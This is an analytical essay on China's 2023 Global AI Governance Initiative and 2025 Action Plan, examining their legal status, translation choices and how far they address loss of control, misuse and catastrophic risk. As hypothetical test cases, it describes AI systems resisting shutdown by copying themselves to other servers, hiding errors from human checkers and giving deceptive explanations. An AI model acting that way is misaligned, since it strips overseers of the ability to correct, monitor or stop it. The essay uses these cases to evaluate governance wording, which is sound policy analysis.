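# What China's Global AI Governance Initiative and Action Plan say about AI risk

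## The two documents and their status

The Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) and the Global AI Governance Action Plan (人工智能全球治理行动计划) are policy texts that set out China's view of how the world should govern artificial intelligence. Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Initiative in October 2023, and China released the Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. "Governance" covers the laws, technical standards, institutions and diplomatic talks through which governments and companies steer the technology, so the texts go well beyond safety to address data centers, sovereignty, electricity and aid to poorer countries. The Initiative takes up two pages in the United Nations' document series, and the Action Plan takes up about four.

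### Where the texts came from

Xi announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, released the text, according to Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative*. The same day, a foreign ministry spokesperson described it to reporters as "China's proposals" on development, security and governance, and tied it to Xi's earlier Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The ministry published the official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), on 20 October.

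Three days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The UN did so under the number A/78/565. Zhang listed five agenda items for it. Two deal with technology and development, and the others are information security, the criminal use of information technology and the treaty that bans biological weapons. The Initiative doesn't mention biological weapons, so the list shows only where Chinese diplomats thought the text belonged.

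It is less clear who wrote the Action Plan. It appeared on 26 July 2025, the opening day of the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. Its first line lists the publishers as the conference and its diplomatic session, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The foreign ministry put the English version, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), on its website just before midnight. On 30 July the ambassador sent the plan to the UN, where it became document A/79/980. In *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, the Spanish version of the covering letter, Fu (2025) presented the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024. The plan was submitted under a single agenda item, on following up the UN's economic and social conferences, without the security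 items used in 2023.

The United States had published its own AI Action Plan on 23 July, and the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) promised "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". The release of the Chinese plan in the same week is weak evidence that it was a reply, because the Shanghai government had announced on 10 July that the conference would open on the 26th. Still, the rivalry may well have influenced how Chinese officials presented the plan.

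### Who has to carry them out

Neither text is legally binding. No state signed or ratified them, and the General Assembly did not vote on them. Any ambassador can ask the UN to circulate a letter, so circulation does not imply the Assembly's approval. The Initiative usually phrases its recommendations with "should", and the Action Plan with "need to". Neither contains a budget, a reporting requirement or a deadline of its own.

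China sometimes makes more specific commitments. In November 2025 it gave a UN commission both texts in both languages, along with a September 2024 plan for building AI skills in developing countries (China 2025). That plan committed the government to holding ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan contains a commitment this easy to check.

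It is also unclear who "we" are in the Action Plan. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) listed ten joint hosts of the conference, including the foreign ministry, the Cyberspace Administration, the Shanghai government and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. The plan names none of them. At the High-Level Meeting, the deputy foreign minister, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, thanked "all countries for their contributions to its adoption". This suggests a negotiated text, but the plan does not list the countries that adopted it. Chinese media also differed on whose plan it was. In China Daily, Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, called it "jointly initiated by China and global partners", while the Global Times headline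 of Chen and Zhang (2025), *中国发布人工智能全球治理行动计划,传递出哪些信号?*, said that China had released it.

The *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that works on AI safety, calls the plan's practical impact uncertain because it was issued in WAIC's name, not directly by the central government, and no body has been publicly identified to implement it. For example, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the NDRC could each claim responsibility for the plan's proposed emergency-response arrangements, or each leave them to the others. WAIC lasts only three days, so it can't be held accountable for this work during the rest of the year. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed the morning the plan came out and which was established in July 2026, could in principle take on some of it.

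The Action Plan is still an official document. The foreign ministry published it, a deputy minister praised it, and an ambassador sent it to the UN. It is good evidence of the position China wants to be known for, but not of what any Chinese ministry has to do.

Issuing it in the conference's name was also a choice. WAIC had issued its 2024 Shanghai Declaration on AI governance the same way. But at the July 2026 conference, the NDRC and other departments issued a new plan on AI cooperation in their own names, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes another plan released there under the industry ministry's guidance. One guess is that using the conference's name in 2025 let foreign participants associate themselves with the text without signing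 anything.

### What the points are about

The Initiative opens with a three-paragraph preamble that pairs "huge opportunities" with "unpredictable risks" and gives development and security equal weight. Eleven unnumbered proposals follow. The Action Plan has a short introduction with six principles, then thirteen numbered points. The principles are, in order, AI for good and for the people (向善为民), respect for sovereignty, an orientation towards development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

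Sorting the proposals and points by their main subject gives a rough idea of the balance (the Initiative's proposals take their numbers here from their order in the text):

| Main subject | Initiative | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Development, access and sovereignty | 4 of 11 (1, 2, 4, 11) | 9 of 13 (1–6, 9, 11, 12) |
| Preventing harm | 6 of 11 (3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10) | 1 of 13 (10) |
| Mixed or procedural | 1 of 11 (9) | 3 of 13 (7, 8, 13) |

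Which proposals count as being about harm is partly a judgment call. The harm row includes six from the Initiative, covering criminal and military uses of AI, testing by level of risk, privacy, discrimination, ethics review and the use of AI to guard against AI. Leaving out privacy, discrimination and ethics review would reduce the count to three. Adding the second proposal, which is about sovereignty but also opposes using AI to spread disinformation, would raise it to seven. The share falls from 2023 to 2025 on any of these counts. Nine points of the Action Plan are about seizing opportunities, innovating, equipping industry, building infrastructure, sharing open-source software, supplying data, using AI in public services, helping developing countries catch up digitally and training their people. Point 10 is the only one wholly about safety.

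Outside readers have drawn similar conclusions. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* noted that the Initiative borrowed the language of British and American proposals on testing and risk management, but that Beijing also used it to protect its sovereignty and its access to AI. *From innovation to deployment* (Wu, 2025) argued that the Action Plan treats AI less as a laboratory invention than as infrastructure for governments and industry to use. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a survey of AI policy around the world since 2025, found a similar pattern beyond China, reporting that security issues "have relatively weakened in emphasis".

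Still, a count by main subject understates how much the Action Plan says about safety, because most of its safety proposals are clauses in points about something else. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, occurs in eight of the thirteen points. The plan proposes safety guidelines for open-source communities (point 5), regular safety assessments of AI in public services (point 9), and platforms through which countries would accept each other's safety tests (point 12). Concordia AI considered the safety proposals detailed.

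### Loss of control, misuse and catastrophe

The word "risk" can cover anything from a leaked phone number to a war. Three narrower concerns dominate the debate about advanced AI and are a better test of the two texts.

Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, gave an example at WAIC that July. He said that once AI runs its own training, it will develop faster and could move beyond what humans can predict or control.

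Misuse is harm that people do with AI. At the same conference, Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state-affiliated research academy, warned that advanced AI could help people use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials as weapons. Chinese policy texts divide misuse into malicious use (恶用), mistaken use (误用) and abuse (滥用), but English versions tend to blur the distinction.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or human extinction. Either misuse or loss of control could lead to a catastrophe. For example, terrorists could use a chatbot to help design a virus that kills millions, or an AI system could release an engineered virus after its operators lost control of it. But both also happen on a small scale, as when a scammer clones a voice to empty someone's bank account or a warehouse robot ignores its stop button for a minute. A text can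 therefore discuss misuse at length without addressing catastrophic risk.

### Why both languages matter

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety, the prevention of accidents, and security, protection against enemies or disorder. Faulty brakes in a self-driving car are a 安全 problem, and so are a hacker who steals the passengers' data and a fake video that officials think will cause unrest. Translators working into English have to choose between the two words, and China's official translators have not always chosen the same one.

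The English version of the Initiative never uses the word "safety". The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses 安全性 (the noun for the quality of being 安全), which the English translates as "more secure". In the Action Plan's introduction, the same noun is translated as "safety". Someone who read only the English might conclude that Beijing had moved from a security outlook in 2023 to an AI safety outlook in 2025, but the Chinese word did not change. The translation is inconsistent even within the Action Plan, which uses "safety" in the title of point 10 and "security" in point 8, on technical standards. The 2024 plan for developing countries translates a single 安全 as "safety and security". The Initiative's first proposal translates 社会安全, the safety and order of society, as "social security", which to most English readers means pensions.

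The context often makes clear which sense is meant. The "vision of common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" in the Initiative's preamble is about diplomacy between states, while safety tests for AI systems are mainly a matter of engineering. Where the context doesn't make the sense clear, the text itself is ambiguous, and no English version can preserve that ambiguity.

Elsewhere the English wording is stronger than the Chinese. The opening sentence of the Chinese Action Plan, which Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) carried in full, ends by saying that AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good that benefits humanity. The official English says that AI is one. Economists use "public good" for something that everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a lighthouse. Chinese diplomats use the phrase more loosely for things a country provides for the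 benefit of all; Ma applied it to the new cooperation organization. Under either meaning, it matters whether AI is already a public good or could become one if countries shared it.

Xi had already used the same phrase, 可以是, in a speech to the Politburo that April. CSIS's side-by-side edition, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调* (2025), and the translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) both render it as "can be". The newsletter Sinocism kept the hedge in its own translation of the Action Plan. The UN's Spanish translators followed the official English, so delegates who read the plan in Spanish also got the unhedged claim, although the UN document lists both Chinese and English as original languages. A year later, Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) quoted Xi as saying that AI "should be" an international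 public good, which is an aspiration and much closer to the 2025 Chinese than to its official translation.

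## What "people-centered" and "AI for good" mean in the texts

Chinese officials often use the phrases "people-centered" (以人为本) and "AI for good" (智能向善), but both are rare in the two documents. In the Chinese text of the Initiative from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, each occurs once, "people-centered" in the first proposal and "AI for good" in the third, in quotation marks that flag it as a set phrase. Huanqiu's copy of the Chinese Action Plan contains neither. Its closest wording is 向善为民, among the principles, and 健康向善 ("healthy and towards the good"), which point 3 applies to the range of AI applications that countries should develop.

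"AI for good" appears twice in the English Action Plan, a different count from the Chinese. The translators at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "AI for good" for 向善为民 and "AI-for-good" for 健康向善. They also changed who benefits by translating 为民, which means "for the people" in the sense of the ordinary people a government rules, as "in service of humanity". "People-centered" does not appear in the plan in either language.

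That omission probably means little. China sent the Initiative to a UN commission again in November 2025 with the phrase still in it, and Xi used the phrase in a speech in July 2026. In that speech he also listed China's contributions to AI governance, starting with the Initiative, and did not mention the Action Plan.

### The first proposal: "people-centered"

In the sentence that contains "people-centered", the goal of AI development is humanity's common wellbeing, and the conditions are ensuring 社会安全 (social safety or security) and respecting 人类权益, which the ministry translates as "the rights and interests of humanity". AI should also develop in a way that benefits human civilization. A second sentence adds sustainable development, climate change and biodiversity.

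社会安全, which the official English version misleadingly translates as "social security", also has an administrative meaning. China's emergency law sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and 社会安全 incidents. The 2006 national emergency plan gave terrorist attacks as an example of 社会安全 incidents, and local plans often add protests and riots. The Initiative may use the term more broadly, but a Chinese official who reads the clause will think of public order first.

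人类权益 means the rights and interests of humankind as a whole, though it is easy to mistake for "human rights". The ordinary Chinese term for human rights is 人权, which appears in neither document. 权益 is a looser word, familiar from China's consumer protection law, that covers both rights and interests. It is hard to see how one person could claim a right belonging to humankind against a police force. The Initiative uses 权利, the plain word for a right, twice, both times for rights held by countries, namely to develop and use AI and to take an equal part in governing it.

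Elsewhere, the Initiative proposes protecting individuals' privacy and opposing discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender. But it does not connect those protections to "people-centered", which it explains in terms of humanity and society.

### The third proposal: "AI for good"

智能向善 literally means "intelligence towards the good". The third proposal attaches four things to it:

- **International law.** The Chinese asks developers to comply with "applicable" (适用的) international law. The English is a little weaker, with "respect the relevant international laws".
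- **Common values.** These are peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Xi has promoted this list since 2015, and the party distinguishes it from "universal values", which it rejects as a Western idea. Each government can therefore accept the word "democracy" and supply its own meaning.
- **Crime and terrorism.** Countries should work together against the malicious use and abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups.
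- **Military restraint.** All countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The proposal doesn't name any weapon that they should give up.

All four concern what people do with AI. None concerns how an AI system itself behaves.

### Where the phrases come from

The phrase 以人为本 appears in the *Guanzi*, a collection of ancient Chinese political writings, which advises rulers that taking people as the root is how a great power begins. It entered party doctrine under Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002 to 2012. The Central Committee adopted it in October 2003 as part of a new approach to development. At the 2007 party congress, Hu called it the core of his Scientific Outlook on Development (科学发展观), which the party then wrote into its constitution. Hu was targeting officials who chased economic growth while neglecting health care, pollution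 and the countryside. The doctrine gave individuals no new claims against the state.

Xi's phrase is 以人民为中心, "taking the people as the center", which the Central Committee adopted in October 2015. It uses 人民 where Hu's phrase uses 人. 人 means a person, or people in general, while 人民 means "the people", the political body in whose name the party governs. In Mao's time, 人民 excluded class enemies. The two phrases are still close in meaning, because Hu also explained his in terms of 人民, as development for the people and by the people, with its fruits shared by the people. Official translators used "putting people first" for Hu's phrase and "people-centered" for Xi's, but in the Initiative they translated Hu's phrase as "people-centered", so the English text doesn't show which phrase the Chinese uses.

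We can only guess why the drafters preferred the older phrase, 以人为本. The Initiative never uses the word 人民 ("the people"), but it uses 人类 ("humankind") three times in the sentence about "people-centered" alone. A slogan about the party and the Chinese people would have been out of place in advice to countries such as Brazil or Kenya. The UN's Chinese translators had also already used 以人为本 for the "people-centred" information society that a world summit called for in 2003.

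"AI for good" is a much newer phrase. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has held summits under that English name since 2017. In 2019 the Chinese internet company Tencent adopted a similar slogan, 科技向善 ("technology towards the good"), in its corporate mission. By November 2022 the foreign ministry had paired 以人为本 with 智能向善 in a position paper on AI ethics for a UN arms-control meeting. Both phrases gained Xi's authority when they appeared in the Initiative.

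### Comparison with the OECD

The nearest foreign equivalent is "human-centred", a term in the OECD's AI principles. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, adopted the principles in May 2019 and updated them in May 2024. Chinese writers commonly use 以人为本 for both "human-centred" and "people-centred", so in Chinese, China and the OECD can appear to agree completely.

The OECD's supporting language is different. *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* describes the OECD principles as promoting AI that "respects human rights and democratic values", and the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has the same aim. The principle on human-centred values also lists the dignity and autonomy of individuals. A person can use a human right to object to a government's actions, even if the government is popular and acting for the common good. The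 Chinese texts' reference to the rights and interests of humanity gives that person a much weaker basis for objecting.

China is not an OECD member, but it has accepted the stronger language before. In June 2019, G20 leaders, including Xi, welcomed AI principles that the G20 had drawn from the OECD's and that included human rights. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain why the Initiative, issued four years later, doesn't use the term 人权 (human rights).

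The contrast is limited, though. The OECD principles are not legally binding either, and police in several OECD countries use facial recognition. The term "human-centred" also did not settle what to do about a system that won't stop. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override or decommission a harmful AI system, but it put this under a separate principle, robustness and safety.

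### Three test cases

The table gives a judgment on whether each phrase, read with the rest of its proposal in the Initiative, rules out three quite different uses or behaviors of AI.

| Case | "People-centered" | "AI for good" |
|---|---|---|
| A model resists being shut down | By inference | Not at all |
| A terrorist group uses a model | By inference | Expressly |
| A state defends a surveillance system as public safety | Not at all | By inference, and open to dispute |

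The first proposal does not mention stopping or correcting a machine. A reader could still naturally infer that an AI agent fails to put people first if it copies itself to another server when its operator tries to shut it down. At least one Chinese scholar has read "people-centered" in roughly this way. Li Yan (2024), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated research institute, wrote that people-centered AI is inseparable from preventing risk, including the question of whether the technology itself is safe.

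"AI for good" does even less to rule out an agent that resists shutdown. Such an agent could be doing something everyone considers good, such as forecasting floods, and would not violate any part of the third proposal. The fifth proposal does say that AI should always remain under human control, but it doesn't connect this to either phrase.

The third proposal expressly covers a terrorist group that uses a model to plan an attack, because it names terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. The first proposal covers the same case by inference, through 社会安全. The third proposal leaves each government to decide who belongs to the groups it names. A lone student who used a chatbot to make a pathogen out of curiosity would not obviously belong to any of them, even if many people died.

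"People-centered" is harder to apply to surveillance. A city's police might connect street cameras to a model that recognizes people who have complained about local officials, and alerts officers when one of them buys a train ticket to the capital. The phrase "people-centered" would not stop the police. They could say that the system prevents unrest, and cite the first proposal, which has ensuring 社会安全 (the safety of society) as one of its two conditions. A critic could answer that the system violates the rights and interests of humanity, but the police would reply that it makes the city safer.

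The critic would find more support in "AI for good", since the common values include justice and freedom, and applicable international law can include human rights treaties. But "applicable" may exclude the main treaty that protects privacy, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but has not ratified. The Initiative's separate privacy proposal opposes the "illegal" collection of personal information, so it does not rule out surveillance that domestic law permits.

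The Action Plan lists 向善为民 among its principles without explaining it, so all three cases rest on inference in that text. The second half of the phrase means "for the people", which is exactly how the police in the example would describe their work.

### The phrases in July 2026

Xi used 以人为本 once in his keynote at the 2026 WAIC on 17 July. In the bilingual text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he never used 智能向善 but said 向上向善 ("upward and towards the good") three times. In the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi calls on countries to "take a people-centered approach and develop AI for the positive and for good". Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses the Hu-era English phrase "putting people first".

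The English translation of 向上向善 does not convey the phrase's background in Chinese internet policy. In 2016 Xi called for an online culture that was 向上向善. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which select what users see next, require companies to spread "positive energy" (正能量) and to steer their algorithms 向上向善. "Positive energy" is the party's term for uplifting content, including content that supports its line. Near the end of the 2026 speech, Xi said he hoped AI would become a powerful 正能量 for humanity, which the official translators rendered as "a mighty force". To a Chinese regulator, "good" AI therefore includes AI that produces content the party favors, although the words also have an ordinary, harmless meaning and Xi was speaking to foreign guests about wellbeing.

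The 2023 Initiative called for AI development to conform to "common values". In the speech, Xi went further and said that these values should shape the values of AI itself, which is closer to a demand about how models behave. But he said this in a passage on protecting cultural diversity, and discussed human control in a separate passage on risk. In one of his closing sentences, he also listed the 向上向善 direction and measures against loss of control separately.

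The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also lists "people-centered approach" and "AI for good" as principles and covers human control and terrorist misuse separately, in points 7 and 10. In 2023, the clause on terrorists was part of the "AI for good" proposal. The drafters would have had less reason to spell out these dangers if they had thought either phrase already covered them.

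The agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, also uses the term "people-centered". Representatives of 29 countries signed it on 16 July. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it commits the organization to the "people-centered principle" and to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's Chinese report of the ceremony uses Hu's phrase, 以人为本. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later, the ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members, but it still described the organization as in preparation.

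A treaty carries more legal weight than the Initiative or the Action Plan, but the people-centered clause may not require much of members. Xinhua reported in July that the organization would focus on building AI skills in developing countries, matching technology suppliers with countries that want the technology, and supporting the UN's role and its development goals. It added that membership would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. A government that joins therefore has little reason to expect the clause to stop it from building or using a particular system.

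## What the texts say about loss of control, misuse and catastrophic risk

The two set phrases leave much to inference, so any real protection against the dangers of advanced AI has to come from more specific wording elsewhere in the texts. The Initiative has little such wording, and the later Action Plan has less. The table gives the closest wording on each of the three concerns, in Chinese and in the official English.

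| Concern | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control"; 可控性, "controllable" | 安全可控, "safety and controllability"; 可控性, "controllability" |
| Misuse | 恶用滥用, "misuse and malicious use", by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups | 误用、滥用, "misuse and abuse", with no actors named |
| Catastrophic risk | 难以预知的各种风险, "unpredictable risks"; 攸关全人类命运, "bears on the future of humanity" | 前所未遇风险挑战, "unprecedented risks and challenges" |

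Neither text contains the term 失控 (loss of control) or mentions catastrophe, extinction, superintelligence, or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The word 生物 ("biological") occurs once in each text, as part of the word for "biodiversity".

### Human control in the Initiative

The clause on human control is in the Initiative's fifth proposal and applies to 研发主体, "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that develop AI. In the same sentence, the Initiative asks them to make AI more explainable and predictable, use more accurate data, and build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. These requests fit with human control because developers can more easily correct a system when they can explain and predict what it does. But the sentence doesn't require operators to be able to switch a system off, or developers to show that it can be switched off.

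A Chinese state committee of AI specialists did cover switching off AI systems in the ethical norms it published in September 2021. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the rights to refuse an AI service and to withdraw from an interaction or "terminate" the system's operation at any time. The Chinese word translated as "terminate", 中止, is closer to "suspend". The Initiative repeats word for word the clause that follows these rights in the norms, but leaves out the rights, which explained it.

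The clause is also limited evidence of Chinese thinking in 2023, because the committee wrote it more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It can't have begun as a response to the alarm about advanced AI that followed the release, though the drafters may still have chosen it with that alarm in mind.

### What "controllable" can mean

The Action Plan has no clause on human control. It repeats four nouns from the Initiative's preamble in the same order (safety, reliability, controllability and fairness) and lists 安全可控, "safe and controllable", as one of its six principles. It drops predictability, which matters because people can't easily stop a system in time if they can't predict what it will do.

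How much the plan lost depends on what 可控 means, and Chinese writers use it for at least four things.

One meaning of "controllability" is human oversight. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from a security studies center at Tsinghua University, gives "human control" as another name for controllability. It defines the term as requiring that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate an AI system's behavior. If the Action Plan's drafters used the word this way, they only shortened the Initiative's clause.

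可控 can also refer to cybersecurity, meaning that no intruder can take over a system. China's February 2017 draft rules for reviewing IT products used "security and controllability" as their basic criteria and listed illegal control and interruption of a product among the risks.

The third meaning is reliance on domestic technology. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) traced how 安全可控 became a policy priority as Chinese officials worried about American equipment in their networks. Rules for banks in September 2014 required the intellectual property in certain software and hardware to be Chinese-owned and the supply chain to be "controllable". Suppliers also had to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. China suspended the rules the following year, after American officials raised them at the World Trade Organization, but the phrase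 stayed in use.

Finally, political control lets the authorities determine what a system tells people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the Communist Party's focus on "information content risks" from AI as unwavering.

A system can be controllable in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a Chinese bank runs a Chinese model on Chinese chips, behind a good firewall, and the model never produces a sentence that a censor would object to. The bank could reasonably call the model controllable. But if the model starts hiding its mistakes from the employees who check its trades, and moves its work to another server when they try to stop it, it is out of control in the sense that worries AI safety researchers.

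The Chinese wording of the Action Plan makes "controllability" even vaguer. In the official English, the plan aims to unleash AI's potential while ensuring "its safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", where "its" most naturally refers to AI. Huanqiu's copy of the Chinese instead has 其发展的, "of its development", so the development of AI has to be controllable, which could mean the pace and direction of an industry. The Initiative uses the same nouns to describe AI technologies.

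So 可控 in the Action Plan is compatible with human oversight but doesn't require it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies similarly wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2026 WAIC, that what "control" means in Chinese AI policy "can vary widely". Concordia AI reported that Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that humanity should always control AI, so the plan's omission of this principle wasn't a change in the official line. But the omission lets a government or company endorse the whole plan without accepting the principle.

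### Three Chinese words for misuse

误用 (mistaken use) would cover a hospital that sets children's doses with a model trained only on data from adults. 恶用 (malicious use) would cover a gang that clones a daughter's voice to steal from her parents. Chinese policy documents have used 滥用 (abuse) for both careless and malicious use.

The *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) came from the same state committee that later wrote the 2021 ethical norms. Their Chinese text, which is more exact than the English, calls for avoiding 误用 (mistaken use) and prohibits 滥用 (abuse) and 恶用 (malicious use). The norms treat 滥用 as milder. Article 19 groups it with 误用 and calls on users to avoid harming others unintentionally, while Article 20 prohibits 恶用, along with using AI for illegal activities or to endanger national and public security. A Chinese defense ministry statement,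 quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, refers to 误用、滥用甚至恶用, "mistaken use, abuse or even malicious use". All these documents treat 恶用 as a serious wrong, and the Action Plan omits it while using the other two terms.

The official English translations use "misuse" for both 滥用 in the Initiative and 误用 in the Action Plan, so someone comparing only the English versions wouldn't see that the Chinese terms differ.

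### Who misuses AI

The Initiative's third proposal lists terrorists and criminal groups among those who might do harm. Its second proposal opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' affairs. The foreign ministry's Chinese text of the second proposal refers to exploiting 人工智能技术优势, an "advantage in AI technology", but the English mentions only "AI technologies", so the Chinese is more clearly a complaint about technologically stronger states. Neither version clearly covers a government that uses AI to deceive its own citizens.

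The Action Plan has none of this. Its only reference to misuse is a clause in point 10 on making AI services traceable, which doesn't specify who might misuse them. The clause may use 误用、滥用 loosely, to cover criminals as well, because traceability is most useful against people who want to hide what they did. A hospital that makes an honest mistake with a model usually has no reason to hide which model it used.

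The conference format doesn't explain why the Action Plan leaves out terrorists. A year earlier, WAIC issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which named the same three groups as the Initiative and called for preventing "misuse, abuse or malicious use". The declaration also said that the use of AI to prevent AI risks should rest on "human decision-making and supervision". The drafters may have thought the Initiative had already settled the principle and wanted the Action Plan to concentrate on practical work, but that wouldn't explain why the plan doesn't propose police cooperation against terrorists, which is practical work.

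The Action Plan's lack of a military clause is easier to explain, because China sets out its position on military AI in separate papers. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asked countries to keep weapon systems under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time, and not to seek "absolute military advantage". The Initiative asked only for a "prudent and responsible attitude". *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a later submission to the UN on military AI, repeated the Initiative's wording and again asked for human control of weapons.

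### Phrases that come close to catastrophe

The Initiative's phrase "unpredictable risks" describes how hard the risks are to foresee but doesn't indicate their size. A faulty update that sends every delivery to the same address may be unpredictable without being catastrophic, whereas experts have warned for years about an engineered pandemic, which would be catastrophic. The Action Plan's phrase "unprecedented risks" also leaves the size of the risks unclear.

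The strongest phrase is the Initiative's statement that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity", but it is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, and the Action Plan omits it. The Chinese is a little weightier, since 命运 means fate or destiny, and 攸关 is familiar from an idiom for matters of life and death. A reader worried about human extinction could reasonably take the sentence as an acknowledgment of that risk. However, 命运 is also the word in 人类命运共同体, Xi's slogan about a "community with a shared future for mankind", which appears in the Initiative's next paragraph and which Chinese diplomats apply to trade, health and development.

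Earlier Chinese documents used stronger language about risk. The 2021 position paper on military AI has a sentence very close to one in the Initiative's preamble. Both sentences begin with challenges to world peace and development, commit countries to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, and call for dialogue and effective governance. The stated purpose changed from preventing "serious harms or even disasters" in 2021 to promoting AI technologies "to benefit humanity" in 2023. The earlier paper was about weapons, so there was some reason to use softer language in a general text.

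That reason doesn't apply to the 2019 principles, which were about AI in general. They ended with a call for continuous research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The Initiative's first proposal uses nearly the same words about a beneficial direction but doesn't call for research into more advanced AI. This may be the omission most relevant to catastrophic risk, because such a call would have committed countries to studying the risks of systems that did not yet exist.

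### The safety measures in the Action Plan

The Action Plan says less about dangers than the Initiative does, but it proposes more tools for addressing them. Most are in point 10, and their value depends on details the plan leaves out.

**Risk assessment and testing** could help against all three concerns. Before releasing a model, a developer could test whether it gives a novice useful help with making a pathogen, or whether it tries to disable the software that monitors it. The plan doesn't specify what to test for, so a country that checked only for wrong answers and forbidden content could say that it had a "risk testing and evaluation system". Mutual recognition of safety tests, in point 12, would help countries that can't afford their own test laboratories, but they would accept weak tests as easily as good ones.

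The Action Plan only asks countries to "explore" approaches such as **tiered management**, in which regulators would impose stricter requirements on riskier systems. This requires a scale for grading risk. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from the Chinese standards committee TC260, has such a scale. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it grades risks from low to extremely serious by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. If countries sorted systems by use alone, they could miss a general-purpose model whose capabilities make it dangerous.

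Of the plan's measures, **threat-information sharing and emergency response** are best suited to catastrophes that cross borders. If a laboratory in Singapore discovered that a popular model could help attackers shut down power grids, it could warn other countries the same day, and they could restrict the model or protect the grids. But the plan provides no contact point, and governments may be reluctant to tell rivals about their weaknesses. In a loss-of-control emergency, the response would also have to begin while someone could still shut the system down.

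Interpretability research, which studies how models reach their outputs, bears most directly on loss of control because it might reveal that a system is deceiving its operators. The Chinese term, 可解释性, also covers the less demanding goal of explainability, which the Tsinghua glossary defines as an AI system's ability to reveal its reasoning to people in an understandable way. This is useful for explaining why a loan application was rejected, but much less useful for detecting deception, since a deceptive system could give a convincing explanation that has little to do with what it is really doing. Researchers therefore need ways to check a system's internal workings without relying on its own account.

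**Traceability** records, which show who used a service and for what, help investigators find a scammer and may deter others who fear punishment. They are a poor defense against a terrorist who expects to die. The same records could help engineers work out what went wrong after an AI agent behaves unexpectedly.

None of these measures sets a threshold at which someone must act. A developer could find that its model copies itself to other machines, report this in a risk assessment and release the model anyway without contradicting anything in the plan. At the same conference, Chinese researchers at Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a fuller framework, with early warning indicators and red lines for dangers that include biological risks, strategic deception and self-replication. A year later, Yao still listed "drawing clear red lines on security issues" as a future task.

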